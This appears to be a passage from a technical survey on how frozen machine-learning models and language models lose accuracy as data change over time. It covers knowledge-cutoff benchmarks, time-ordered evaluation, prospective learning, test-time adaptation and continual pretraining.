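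The condition often fails when people act on a cut-off. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below some level. A tiny change in the model can move a student across the cut-off and change the outcome. There may then be no stable model. Suppose drivers avoid a road when an app gives at least a 50% chance of a jam, and fill it otherwise. The road stays clear when the forecast is 50% or higher and jams when it is lower, so retraining will alternate between forecasts of 0% and 100%, and each will be wrong.

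Farina and Perdomo prove that a random mixture of models can be stable however people react. As in online-to-batch conversion, the developer picks one of an online learner's saved models at random. On the data this mixture produces, no single model can beat it by more than the learner's average regret. But the mixture may predict poorly. In the traffic example, a stable mixture switches between forecasts just below and just above 50%, which is hardly better than always predicting 50%.

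Each round of online learning also requires deploying a new model. For a general convex loss, reducing the average regret to 0.001 could take about a million rounds, taking the unstated constants as 1. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces this to roughly $d\ln(1/0.001)$ for a model with $d$ parameters, or about 70 rounds for ten parameters. Farina and Perdomo note that a large social media platform might manage only a few dozen deployments a year. If reactions are weak enough to satisfy the earlier condition, averaging the parameters of the models in their mixture gives one stable model that the developer can freeze.

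Language models can create a similar loop, because developers may train new models on text that earlier ones generated. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites evidence that repeated training on generated text can make some kinds of text disappear from a model's output. A frozen model avoids this damage because it never trains on the new text.

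## How fast do frozen models lose accuracy in practice?

Web pages are useful for measuring how models lose accuracy over time because crawlers record when they collected each page. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) studied three large collections of web text, spanning 2013 to 2025, that developers use to train language models. For each year in each collection, they trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on that year's text alone, then tested it on text from the other years.

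Some years' text is harder to predict than others for any model, so they compared each model with the one trained on the test year. Write $L(s,t)$ for the average log-loss, on text from year $t$, of the model trained on year $s$. The excess loss is

$$\Delta L(s,t)=L(s,t)-L(t,t).$$

Suppose that on text from 2023, the 2013 model has a loss of 3.3 and the 2023 model has a loss of 3.1. The excess loss is 0.2, so the 2013 model typically gives the correct next word about 18% less probability than the 2023 model does.

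In all three collections, excess loss was smallest between neighbouring years and grew smoothly as the years moved apart. Across the same gap, it was larger when a model predicted later text, as a frozen model in use always does, than when it predicted earlier text. A likely reason is that pages from 2023 still discuss the events of 2013, but the reverse is impossible. Total variation distance can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both directions.

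The text changes partly because the way it is collected changes. In all three collections, the mix of topics changed most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl, which gathers the pages, began to cover many more sites. A model's users may not have noticed any difference that year, so excess loss may overstate how much worse a frozen model gets for them.

Thomas and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to identify the type of flaw behind a reported software vulnerability. With a fixed number of labelled examples, the model was on average 2.6 points more accurate on the following year's reports when all the examples came from the most recent year than when they came from all years so far.

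### How quickly a test score goes out of date

Thomas and colleagues tested 19 open models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 12 datasets with dated examples. The tasks included classifying patents, matching legal citations and answering biomedical questions. They used each model's score on one year's examples to predict its score on a later year's. The models stayed the same, so only the test data changed.

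The error of these predictions grew steadily as the gap increased from one year to eight. With monthly scores, it grew almost linearly over gaps of up to four years, and large errors grew the most. The 90th-percentile error rose by 2.5 percentage points.

Benchmarks usually ignore dates and report one average over all their examples. The researchers compared this practice with methods that use the order of the scores:

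| How the next score is predicted | Average error, yearly scores (points) | Average error, monthly scores (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Latest score only | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Using only the latest yearly score cut the error by about a third. For monthly scores, it worked better to use exponential smoothing, which averages past scores but gives recent ones more weight. This is probably because one month has few examples, so its score is partly luck. A developer deciding how much history to average therefore faces the same trade-off as one choosing a window of data for retraining.

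Scores change faster in some fields than in others. Thomas and colleagues predicted a model's score on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with known release dates. Their average error was about 8 points when they used the previous month's score and 19 points when they used a score from a year earlier.

A developer who relies on an average of past scores can also choose the wrong model. One of the 12 datasets comes from Wild-Time, a 2022 benchmark by Yao and colleagues for studying natural changes over time in several domains. The task is to assign a research paper to one of 172 subject categories using only its title. Llama-3.1-70B had the highest average past score in all 11 years tested, but a smaller Qwen3 model was the best in ten of them. Across all the datasets, methods that use the dates roughly halved the share of yearly choices that lost more than two points of accuracy.

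With monthly data, a model's latest score predicted its accuracy more closely than its long-run average did, but choosing by the latest score identified the best model less often. Most of the latest score's advantage was in reducing prediction errors shared by all the models. For example, a month of hard questions lowers every model's score without changing their ranking.

Evaluations lose their value faster in some fields than in others. Another experiment used evaluations to choose between a model trained on all web text so far and one trained on only the last five years. The latest year's evaluation identified the better model in 97% of cases. On general web text, a five-year-old evaluation did so only 51% of the time, which is about chance. On medical and scientific papers, old evaluations remained about as reliable as new ones.

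### Why random splits hide the decline

Developers often shuffle their examples and hold out a random part as the test set. This makes the test examples resemble the training examples, but the score measures accuracy over the whole past period and doesn't measure how accurate the model will be afterward.

Suppose a lender has 10,000 loans from each year from 2015 through 2024. Its model misjudges 6% of borrowers from the years in its training data, and the error rate rises by one percentage point for each year after that. If the lender holds out a random fifth of the loans for testing, the test error is 6%, because every test loan comes from a year that also appears in the training data. But if the lender then freezes the model, the error rate will be 7% in 2025 and 11% in 2029.

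A time-ordered split would have revealed this. If the lender trains on loans up to 2022 and tests on later ones, the error rate rises from 7% for 2023 to 8% for 2024.

A random split can also leak information from the future. If a factory closure causes fifty borrowers to default at once, about forty end up in the training data and ten in the test set. The model can learn from the forty that the factory's workers default, which raises its test accuracy on the other ten. In use, it would have to make those predictions before the closure.

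Time-ordered tests have drawbacks too. The tested model isn't trained on the newest loans, so it is slightly more out of date than the one the lender will deploy. A single split also covers only one stretch of time, so a slump in 2023 would look like the model ageing. The lender can partly correct for this by repeating the test with several earlier cut-off dates, which is called backtesting in finance.

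The same problem arises when a model is used on data from a different group of people. Thomas and colleagues recall an early competition in reading handwritten digits, run by the American standards agency NIST. Census workers had written the training digits, and high-school students had written the official test digits. Systems that misread fewer than 1% of held-out digits from the census workers did substantially worse on the students' digits. Yann LeCun later built the MNIST dataset from the same material, putting both groups in both the training and the test set. Because the two sets are alike, a good score on MNIST can't show how a model would do on a third group of writers.

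### What happens at a knowledge cutoff

A language model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested what models know around this date with 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts, each linked to the month it became public, between January 2023 and September 2026. One question asks on which day in August 2024 the S&P 500 share index had its lowest close. The researchers chose facts that were hard to predict from earlier information, and the models had to answer from memory. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

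For five models, they compared accuracy on the first four and the last four months of roughly the year before the model's release. They put the same questions to four older Qwen2.5 models as controls:

| Model | Fall in accuracy (points) | Average fall of the controls (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.2 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.8 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.8 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 13.9 | 3.7 |
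| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.1 | 3.9 |

The control models were released before any of these months, and their accuracy averaged close to 25%. Their accuracy fell slightly, which suggests that the later questions were slightly harder to guess. We can't tell from this whether the later facts were also harder to know, because the accuracy of a model that is already guessing has almost no room to fall.

The size of each fall depends largely on how accurate the model was to begin with. The two GPT models averaged well over 50% across the period, while Gemini and Qwen averaged about a third, so their accuracy had less room to fall. Facts like these are a practical example of Hanneke's cells that contain no training examples, so a frozen model can only guess, no matter how capable it is.

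A model's accuracy often declines gradually for facts from the last several months before its training cutoff. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy started to decline with facts from October 2025 and was lowest for facts from June 2026. One likely reason is that people keep writing about events long after they happen, so the newest events have the least coverage when training ends.

Developers' stated cutoffs are only a rough guide to when a model's accuracy falls. Anthropic gives two dates for Claude Haiku 4.5, February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for the end of the training data. The model scored 37% on facts from January 2025 and 27% on those from February, which fits the earlier date. But the estimated end of the decline ranged from July 2024 to April 2025, depending on the sample of questions. OpenAI was more cautious. It stated cutoffs of 16 February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30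 April for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model's accuracy reached its lowest level until June.

The cutoff also differs between subjects. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached its lowest level in March 2026 for market-wide movements, in June for industries and supply chains, and around August for economic data and policy. A user who relies on one date for all three could trust the model months too long on some questions.

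### Lost facts and lost skill

A model that lacks the latest facts may still reason well from facts it is given. Li and colleagues tested this using the quarterly earnings of 50 American companies. In the recall test, the model was given only the company and the quarter and had to state the earnings per share. In the forecasting test, it estimated the same figure from material published before the quarter began, including the previous four quarters' results and the company's guidance.

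GPT-5.6 Sol recalled 87% of the results published before its knowledge began to fade, but only 31% of those published after the decline ended. Relative to an older control model on the same questions, its recall fell by 47 percentage points. By the same measure, GPT-5.6 Luna's recall fell by 16 points, while the losses of Qwen3.8 and Claude Haiku 5.5 were too small to distinguish from chance.

Sol's average forecast error also rose, from 0.14% to 0.30% of the share price. But the control model's error rose slightly more, so the later quarters were probably harder to forecast. On this measure, none of the four models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy relative to the control. The main exception was on a different measure, the share of forecasts that came close to the true figure, where Luna lost 12 points relative to the control. With so many comparisons, one such result could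 easily be due to chance.

So Sol lost most of its recall of new results without a measurable loss of forecasting skill. But the test covers only a short time after each cutoff. Companies publish results months after a quarter begins, so some forecasts started from a date before the models' cutoff. A model two years past its cutoff might do worse, for example if companies had changed how they report results.

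A model can also seem skilled at prediction because it remembers what happened. Li and colleagues asked the same four models to rank 30 American shares and funds each month by expected return, using past price data. They scored each ranking by its correlation with the actual returns, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. After the models' knowledge had faded, this correlation fell by 0.33 relative to the control model. The models may have remembered how some of the earlier prices moved. But three of the four models could be tested on only three later months, and the same experiment with Chinese assets found no significant fall.

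### Forecasting the news

In 2021, Lazaridou and colleagues showed that a language model predicted text less well when the text was newer than its training data. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) tested whether models also answer questions about newer events less accurately. A language model wrote questions from each day's news articles, and the tested models answered them without seeing the articles. The study used 31,510 questions from January 2020 to December 2024.

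Over the five years, average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on yes-or-no questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on questions with four options. Part of the drop came from refusals to answer, which the researchers counted as errors. Mixtral-8x7B scored only 36% on the yes-or-no questions of 2024, below the 50% expected from random guessing, because it often refused to predict the future.

GPT-4, with a cutoff of April 2023, correctly answered 71% of the four-option questions from 2021, 67% of those from 2022, 56% from 2023 and 52% from 2024. GPT-3.5, with a cutoff of September 2021, fell from 50% on questions from 2021 to 41% on those from 2023, then scored 43% on those from 2024. We would expect this levelling off if a model first loses recent facts and then has only general knowledge left, which ages more slowly. But one model over three years is weak evidence for this explanation.

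When Dai and colleagues gave the models the article behind each question, accuracy rose to around 90%, so missing facts caused most of the errors. Giving them an archive of older articles helped less, and the benefit shrank soon after the archive's last date. In some cases, Llama-3-8B did worse with outdated articles than with none.

Even when given the right article, most models became less accurate over the five years. The researchers attribute this to the models' outdated representations of language, but the articles or questions may also have become harder. The models that wrote the questions also changed in late 2024. None of the tested models had seen text from the whole period, so the experiment has no up-to-date model for comparison.

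### Comparing models with different cutoffs

Comparing models with different cutoffs on the same questions can separate these explanations. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, used 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. They told the models to use only information from before 2023 and scored each forecast by its squared error, so always answering 50% gives an error of 0.25.

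The last three months of 2024 fell after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. On questions about those months, GPT-5.1 had an average error of 0.204 and DeepSeek 0.136, although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions from after both cutoffs. Each model's error jumped at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 in September 2024 and 0.17 for DeepSeek in January 2025. Because the jumps came at different times, they probably weren't caused by the questions suddenly becoming harder.

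The nine models tested had an average error of 0.11 on events before all their training cutoffs and 0.24 on events after them. Human forecasters found the earlier and later questions about equally hard, with errors of 0.232 and 0.243. A developer who tested a model on events from before its cutoff would therefore expect far better forecasts than its users would get.

Telling the models to ignore later information removed only about half of their advantage on past events. Asking them to reason step by step didn't remove the rest, even when the written reasoning contained no forbidden facts. The jump at the cutoff mainly reflects that the models can't recall answers for events after that date, so it isn't evidence that they became worse at forecasting then.

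### Tests that find no decline

If remembered answers explain part of the fall, it should shrink when models can't recognise the questions. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Test of Time*, using a language model to turn theorems from mathematics and physics papers posted between May 2023 and June 2025 into 1,643 multi-step questions. Eight models were on average 2.2 points more accurate on questions from papers posted after their cutoffs than on those from earlier papers.

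Fill-in-the-blank questions from the same kind of source gave a different result. The researchers removed important words from the papers' abstracts and asked models to restore them. Three models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower on papers from after their cutoffs in one set, and three models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower in another.

Rewording test questions can change how much accuracy a model appears to lose after its training cutoff. GPT-4 and GPT-4o do worse on LiveCodeBench problems published after their cutoffs, but the decline disappeared when Zhang and colleagues had a language model reword the problems so that the same solutions still worked. Rewording questions about news events reduced the decline for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini and reversed it for GPT-4.

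To find out why, they took a sample of the public training data for the model OLMo 2 and estimated which documents in it had most influenced the model's answers. They used 40 papers that the model had trained on. The source paper was the most influential document for 78% of the fill-in questions, but for only 18% of the questions written by a language model. The wording of a question therefore seems to determine how much a model can rely on memory.

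These results show that a drop at the cutoff can overstate how much skill a model has lost, but they are weaker evidence that its skill lasts. The 2.2-point rise suggests that the later questions were easier, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that recent papers may include more trivial results. Easier questions could hide a real decline. The theorem questions also contain most of the information needed to solve them, so a model can answer them without any recent facts.

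Scores on LiveCodeBench also kept changing on problems that no model could have seen in training, so memorisation can't explain all the changes. When Thomas and colleagues repeated their analysis using only months after each model's training cutoff, the latest score still predicted the next one with 39% less error than the average of past scores did.

*Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tested 13 models, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, on Metaculus forecasting questions and found no systematic decline as the questions moved further from a model's cutoff. But these were small, old models with little forecasting skill to lose. Their accuracy on yes-or-no questions ranged from 21% to 67%, and nearly all came close to the maximum error when predicting dates. The comparison also begins after the cutoff, so it excludes the point where the simulated-ignorance study found the jump.

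On some tasks, a frozen model does better on later data. Thomas and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna answered questions about the news of 2020 better than those about 2007. On another task, identifying which paper a passage cites, both models did worse on recent papers. All these questions are older than the models' cutoffs, so neither trend can come from ageing. The web may have more text about recent news, which would help explain the first trend. In the citation task, the model must choose from all the papers the source paper cites, which gets harder if reference lists grow longer.

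Two Gemma 3 models were likewise much better at telling true Reddit posts from fake ones when the posts were newer, between 2012 and 2019, although all the posts predated the models' training cutoff. A frozen model's score can therefore rise or fall just because the inputs become easier or harder. Measuring how much accuracy a model loses by being frozen requires testing a second model, trained on newer data, on the same inputs.

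### A credit model's ranking and its probabilities

Rahman and Tabassum compared a frozen loan model with one they retrained every year. Over nine years, the frozen model had a lower average AUC.

AUC measures only how well a model ranks borrowers, so it can stay steady while the model's predicted probabilities become less accurate. Suppose a recession doubles every borrower's chance of default. The riskiest borrowers are still the riskiest, so AUC may hardly change. But among borrowers to whom the frozen model gives a 10% chance of default, 20% now default. A lender that sets interest rates by these predictions will charge too little. Rahman and Tabassum therefore also track calibration error, the typical gap between predicted and actual default rates. A lender can reduce this error by adjusting the probabilities to match recent outcomes, without changing how the model ranks borrowers.

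An average over nine years also doesn't show when the accuracy was lost. A model's AUC averages 0.61 if it falls by 0.01 a year from 0.65 to 0.57, or if it stays at 0.65 for five years and then drops to 0.56 for the last four. The lender has time to notice the gradual decline, but may notice the sudden one only after many bad loans.

Rahman and Tabassum measure instability by averaging the size of the year-to-year changes in AUC and calibration error. This measure detects a model whose performance swings up and down, but it barely distinguishes the two models in this example. Their average yearly changes in AUC are 0.010 and 0.011, so the lender would need to look at each year's figures separately.

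## Can a predictor be built to stay accurate without retraining?

A frozen predictor has fixed parameters, but it can still give different answers at different times. If the date is one of its inputs, it can apply one rule in January and another in July. It can also read recent examples before each prediction, as a language model does. Either approach could keep it accurate while the data change, if its training prepared it for that kind of change.

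### Learning the pattern of change

Some changes repeat, so a lender may see holiday loans every summer and a rush of borrowing every December. In *Prospective Learning*, De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) study learners that try to use such patterns. A prospective learner uses the data up to time $t$ to choose a sequence of predictors $h_{t+1},h_{t+2},\ldots$, one for every future step. In practice, the sequence is a single function that takes time as an extra input.

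Their simplest example is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.2 on odd steps and 0.8 on even steps. A rule that ignores time and always predicts tails is wrong on 20% of odd steps and 80% of even ones, so its error rate is

$$\tfrac12(0.2+0.8)=0.5.$$

A rule that predicts tails on odd steps and heads on even steps is wrong only 20% of the time, the lowest error rate possible. Always predicting heads is wrong more often, and so is guessing.

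A learner that knows the coin alternates needs little data to find this rule. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that heads make up at least half of 25 tosses from odd steps is at most $e^{-2\times25\times0.3^2}\approx0.011$. The same bound applies to tails on even steps, so 50 tosses are enough to find the right rule with probability at least 97%. If the coin went through a cycle of 12 different biases, the learner would need 300 tosses to see each one 25 times. De Silva and colleagues show that, for repeating patterns in general, the data needed grows at most in proportion to the cycle's length. A learner that also has to work out when the coin changes needs more data.

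The learner's goal is a low average loss over the endless future,

$$\limsup_{m\to\infty}\frac1m\sum_{s=t+1}^{t+m}\ell\big(h_s(X_s),Y_s\big).$$

Hanneke's criterion for offline learning has the same form, but here the predictor $h_s$ can vary with time, and so can the correct answer to a given input. The expected value of this loss, given the data so far, is the prospective risk. The main theorem concerns a learner that picks the sequence of predictors with the lowest loss on past data, from a class that grows as data accumulate. If the source is one of a finite number of possibilities, the learner's risk converges to the lowest achievable risk under two assumptions:

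- The class eventually contains sequences whose risk is as close as desired to the lowest achievable.
- For all sequences in the class at once, the loss on past data becomes an accurate estimate of the loss over the whole future.

The second assumption is strong. It fails if the coin stops alternating soon after training ends, because the past data then give the wrong estimate. Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the long-run average. In the switch example, a predictor that is wrong on 523 steps and right on every later one has a prospective risk of zero. The theorem also doesn't establish how much data the learner needs. *Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control* (Bai, Acharyya and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to learners whose actions affect their rewards, and lists the rate of convergence as an open problem.

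Knowing the time doesn't help with changes that come at random. Suppose each symbol is a 0 or a 1 and differs from the one before it 90% of the time. A learner that knows this and has seen the latest symbol can predict the next one with a 10% chance of error. The chance of error rises to 18% two steps ahead and 45% ten steps ahead, and approaches 50% beyond that. Similarly, a lender can't prepare a frozen model for the next recession as it can for December, because it doesn't know when the recession will come.

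De Silva and colleagues tested the idea on images. They cycled through four tasks, switching every ten steps, and the same label stood for a different kind of picture in each task. Networks with time as an input came close to the lowest achievable error, and networks without it did far worse. But the researchers represented time by a set of waves with periods of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 50 steps. One wave had a period of 40 steps, the length of the full cycle, which must have made the pattern easier to find.

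In *Prospective Learning in Retrospect*, Bai, Shuai and colleagues (2025) show that the better way to represent time depends on how the data change. When the boundary between two classes moved steadily in one direction, a network that received time as powers ($t, t^2, t^3$ and so on) predicted better than one that received it as waves, but waves worked better on a repeating pattern. The method still worked when some time steps had no examples and others had several. When the network could use each example only once, it needed about ten times as many examples.

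The developer therefore has to know, or guess, what form the change will take. Suppose a lender's default rate has risen from 7% to 10% over six years. If this is a steady trend, the rate will reach 13% after another six years, but if it is the rising half of a twelve-year cycle, the rate will fall back to 7%. Six years of noisy records may fit both explanations.

### Predicting the next weights from earlier ones

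Developers who update a model regularly often save a copy of its weights, called a checkpoint, with each update. *Temporal Generalization* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2025) tested whether a series of checkpoints can be used to estimate weights that will work well in the future.

They first measured how much worse a model predicts when it is frozen, by comparing a model trained once on news from January 2012 with a copy updated every month. On later news, the frozen model's perplexity was 30% higher than the updated copy's. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log-loss, so the frozen model typically gave the correct next word about 23% less probability.

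The methods they tried can be shown with a single weight that was 0.50 last month and is 0.54 now:

- Averaging the two checkpoints gives 0.52.
- Extrapolating the change by another month gives 0.58.
- Downscaling shrinks the latest weight towards zero. Shrinking it by 5% gives 0.513.

The six tasks included summarising news, sorting research papers by subject and identifying land use from satellite images. The researchers chose each method's settings using past data only. No method consistently beat the latest checkpoint, and most made predictions worse. Downscaling helped on the two tasks that used full news articles but did poorly on the other four. It may have helped because repeated training makes the weights grow, which can make a model overconfident.

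Extrapolation did worse than keeping the latest weights. To see why, the researchers used future data to find the best step size for the news summaries. The best step was often small and sometimes negative, meaning that the weights should have moved back towards their earlier values. One difficulty is that many different settings of a network's weights produce the same predictions, so a change in the weights may not reflect a change in the data. Starting each month's training from the previous month's weights, which keeps the checkpoints closer together, improved every method but didn't make extrapolation reliable.

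An earlier method by Nylund and colleagues successfully extrapolated language models. According to Madaan and colleagues, it relied on unlabelled text from the future period and used labelled future examples to choose its settings. A developer about to freeze a model does not have either kind of data.

These results are compatible with the success of prospective learning on artificial data. The artificial patterns repeated many times during training, while real datasets often contain about ten yearly snapshots, too few to reveal most cycles. Madaan and colleagues also didn't test networks that take time as an input. They conclude that progress depends less on new algorithms than on finding reasonable assumptions about how the data change.

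### Fixed weights that adapt by reading

Solomonoff's predictor has a fixed program but learns from the symbols it reads. A neural network can do something similar if its training data come from many different sources. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, train networks in this way, which is called meta-learning. They repeat three steps:

1. Pick a source at random from a large collection.
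2. Generate a sequence of symbols from it.
3. Train the network to predict each symbol from the ones before it.

The network never learns which source it is reading, so to predict well it has to infer this from the sequence. The method builds on a 2019 result by Ortega and colleagues. If training succeeds completely, the network's prediction for the next symbol is

$$\sum_{\tau}P(\tau\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid x_{<t},\tau),$$

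where $\tau$ runs over the sources in the collection. This is the average of the sources' predictions, weighted by how likely each source is after the symbols so far. These probabilities change as the network reads, although its parameters stay the same.

For example, suppose the sources are coins and every bias is equally common. A fully trained network then follows Laplace's rule of succession. It gives heads a 50% chance before the first toss and an 80% chance after seven heads in eight tosses. It has learned about this coin as an online learner would, without any training on it.

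Grau-Moya and colleagues tested this on sources in which each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones, and for which an optimal predictor is known. After training on about 64 million sequences of 256 symbols, their largest transformer (the type of network used in most language models) matched the optimal predictor. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the transformers did badly, while LSTMs, an older type of network, did better. The team also trained networks on the output of random computer programs, a rough imitation of Solomonoff's mixture, and found that some of the skill carried over to other tasks.

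Meta-learning still makes the i.i.d. assumption, but about whole tasks, as De Silva and colleagues point out. Examples within a sequence may depend on one another, and each sequence may come from a different source. But the sources encountered after training must come from the same collection as those in training, in the same proportions.

Hoeffding's inequality still applies, with the number of sequences in place of the number of examples. A test on a million loans from ten separate markets has only ten sequences, so its margin of error at 95% confidence is 43 percentage points.

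A network can adapt only to sources like those in its training data. If every training coin landed heads between 40% and 60% of the time, a fully trained network would never give heads more than a 60% chance, even after thousands of tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time.

The same limit applies to changes within a sequence. A network trained on coins with fixed biases would react to a sudden change in bias as slowly as Laplace's rule. If the training sources instead switch at random between producing 10% ones and 90% ones, with a 1% chance of switching at each step, the optimal predictor reacts quickly. After a long run of zeros, it gives 1 a probability just above 50% once it has seen two 1s in a row, and a much higher probability after three.

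Language models can also learn from examples in their input, but they don't always do it well. De Silva and colleagues gave two small models, Llama-7B and Gemma-7B, up to 100 coin tosses and a description of the process, and asked for the 20 most likely next outcomes. Their predictions didn't improve with more tosses, even for an ordinary coin. The researchers don't consider the test conclusive, and it is weak evidence about today's much stronger models. Sinha and colleagues found that models can also do worse after reading their own earlier mistakes.

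To adapt in this way, a predictor needs recent examples with correct answers. A lender has this week's applications but won't learn their outcomes until later.

### Adapting to inputs without answers

Test-time adaptation adjusts a deployed model using only the new inputs. It is a practical form of Hanneke's self-adaptive learning, and it can help or harm depending on why the inputs have changed.

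One approach is to measure inputs relative to their current average. Suppose a lender accepts anyone who earns at least 80% of the average applicant's income. When the average is $50,000, the cut-off is $40,000. If all wages and prices rise by half, the average becomes $75,000 and the cut-off rises to $60,000. This adjustment is right because $60,000 now buys what $40,000 used to.

The average might instead have risen because an advertising campaign attracted wealthier applicants. The adapted model would then reject a borrower who earns $50,000, even though they are as safe as before and a model frozen at the old cut-off would accept them. As with reweighting, the new inputs alone can't show which adjustment is right.

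Many neural networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network using averages from the training data. A common form of test-time adaptation replaces those averages with ones from the latest batch of inputs. This can help if, for example, a camera's pictures all become darker.

However, an unusual batch can cause errors. Suppose a factory's inspection system gives good parts scores around 0 and faulty parts scores around 4. In training, half the parts were faulty, so the average score was 2, which was also a good cut-off. If the system resets its cut-off to each batch's average, a batch of only good parts will lower the cut-off to about 0, and the system will reject about half the good parts.

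Another approach adjusts the model until it is more confident about the new inputs. Developers often measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes-or-no prediction with probability $p$ is

$$-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

Entropy is about 0.33 for a prediction of 90% and zero for a prediction of 100%. If good and bad risks form separate clusters that have both moved slightly, reducing entropy can push the model's dividing line into the gap between them, where few applicants fall.

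But entropy doesn't depend on whether the predictions are correct. A model that is certain every borrower will repay has zero entropy, the lowest possible value, and misses every default. If a model is wrong about most self-employed applicants, making it more confident in its answers will reinforce those errors. A developer can limit the damage by keeping a copy of the original model and comparing the two whenever correct answers arrive.

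### Training for the worst plausible change

A developer can also prepare a model for a range of possible changes before freezing it. Suppose a model has one coefficient whose best value is 2.0 today but could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.0 in future, and the extra loss is the square of the coefficient's distance from its best value. If the developer keeps 2.0, the extra loss could reach $0.4^2=0.16$. Choosing 1.8 limits it to $0.2^2=0.04$, but the model then has an extra loss of 0.04 today.

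*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this idea to medical predictions with a method called ADAPT. ADAPT fits a separate model to each past year and to the current year, then keeps every weighted average of these models that still predicts reasonably well on held-out current data. These averages represent the plausible futures, and the final model is the one with the lowest worst-case loss over them.

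Xiong and colleagues tested ADAPT on mental health patients at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group. The task was to predict which patients would attempt suicide within a year. They built models for each year from 2010 to 2020 and measured AUC, where 0.5 is chance. They also measured ageing by the share of a new model's margin over chance that a model eight years older had lost:

| Method | Average AUC in the year of training | Average AUC of older models on 2020 patients | Margin lost after eight years |
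|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 0.881 | 7.7% |
| All years pooled | 0.800 | 0.846 | 12.1% |
| Current year only | 0.763 | 0.829 | over 17% |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 0.808 | 5.2% |

The 2020 patients seem to have been easier to rank than those of most other years, so the two AUC columns are not comparable. Maximin is designed for every mixture of past years, including ones that no longer fit the current data. Its AUC fell the least as the models aged but was the lowest throughout. ADAPT's loss of 7.7% would lower an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.78. When the team tested the older models on 2020 patients at Duke University's hospitals, ADAPT again had the highest average AUC, 0.800 against 0.771 for pooling.

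ADAPT's plausible futures are all averages of past and present models, so none of them continues a trend. If a coefficient has risen from 1.0 to 2.0, it may well be 2.4 next year. In the one-coefficient example, the cautious choice of 1.8 would then have an extra loss of 0.36, compared with 0.16 for keeping 2.0. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that ADAPT assumes future changes will resemble past ones, and that an unprecedented event would call for other measures.

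Other evidence for worst-case training is weaker. Madaan and colleagues' comparison included GroupDRO, which minimises the loss on whichever group of training examples the model predicts worst. Like the other methods, GroupDRO had no consistent advantage across their datasets.

### Updating at intervals

Regular updating is the alternative to all of these methods. For language models, the new data already contain the correct answers, because the task is to predict the next word of existing text. But training a large model from scratch takes a lot of compute. Continued pretraining takes less, since it starts from the existing weights and trains them on newer text. The main risk is forgetting, because the new training can overwrite what the model learned before.

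In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) simulated eleven years of monthly updates using 114 collections of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. They compared the updated models with seven models trained from scratch, about one every two years. All had three billion parameters. The updated models used 440 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in total, while the seven trained from scratch used 1.16 trillion, 2.6 times as many.

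The researchers tested each model on text from its own month and from earlier and later ones. The table gives typical perplexity relative to a model trained from scratch on all the months together:

| Training method | Earlier months | Same month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates with new text only | +8.5% | −1.1% | +15.6% |
| Updates with half new and half old text | −0.2% | +1.6% | +16.6% |
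| Updates with equal shares of every month so far | +0.1% | +4.5% | +17.8% |
| Retraining about every two years | −0.3% | +3.8% | +17.7% |

Models updated with new text alone forgot some of what they had learned about older pages. Mixing in old text, a method called replay, prevented this. When every month had an equal share of the text, only 1% of the hundredth update was new, so the model was slow to learn about recent pages. Models updated with half new and half old text, and with a learning rate that was lowered over time, nearly matched the retrained models on older text and beat them on current text.

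The last column covers text from after updating stops, averaged over all the later months available, which is up to eleven years for the earliest models. Every method's perplexity on this text was 16–18% above the reference, so none of them produced a model that stayed up to date without further training.

The best amount of replay depends on the subject. PyTorch, a programming library, came out in 2016, so older web pages contain nothing about it. On PyTorch documentation, training on equal shares of data from every month raised perplexity to 12.6% above the reference, while models trained on new text alone roughly matched the reference. On questions about mathematics, which changes more slowly, equal shares worked better. No updating method matched retraining on every test. On 22 tests of general ability, the best updated model averaged 50.1%, compared with 50.6% for retraining. Li and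 colleagues did not count the cost of storing old data.

Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, updated six open models with one to eight billion parameters once each, using web pages collected after each model's knowledge cutoff. They tested the models on Dai and colleagues' news questions using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each possible answer equal weight. Scores rose by an average of 0.043 on questions from after the cutoff and 0.027 on earlier ones, and five of the six models improved in each case. On 13 tests of general ability, every model's average stayed within one percentage point of its original level.

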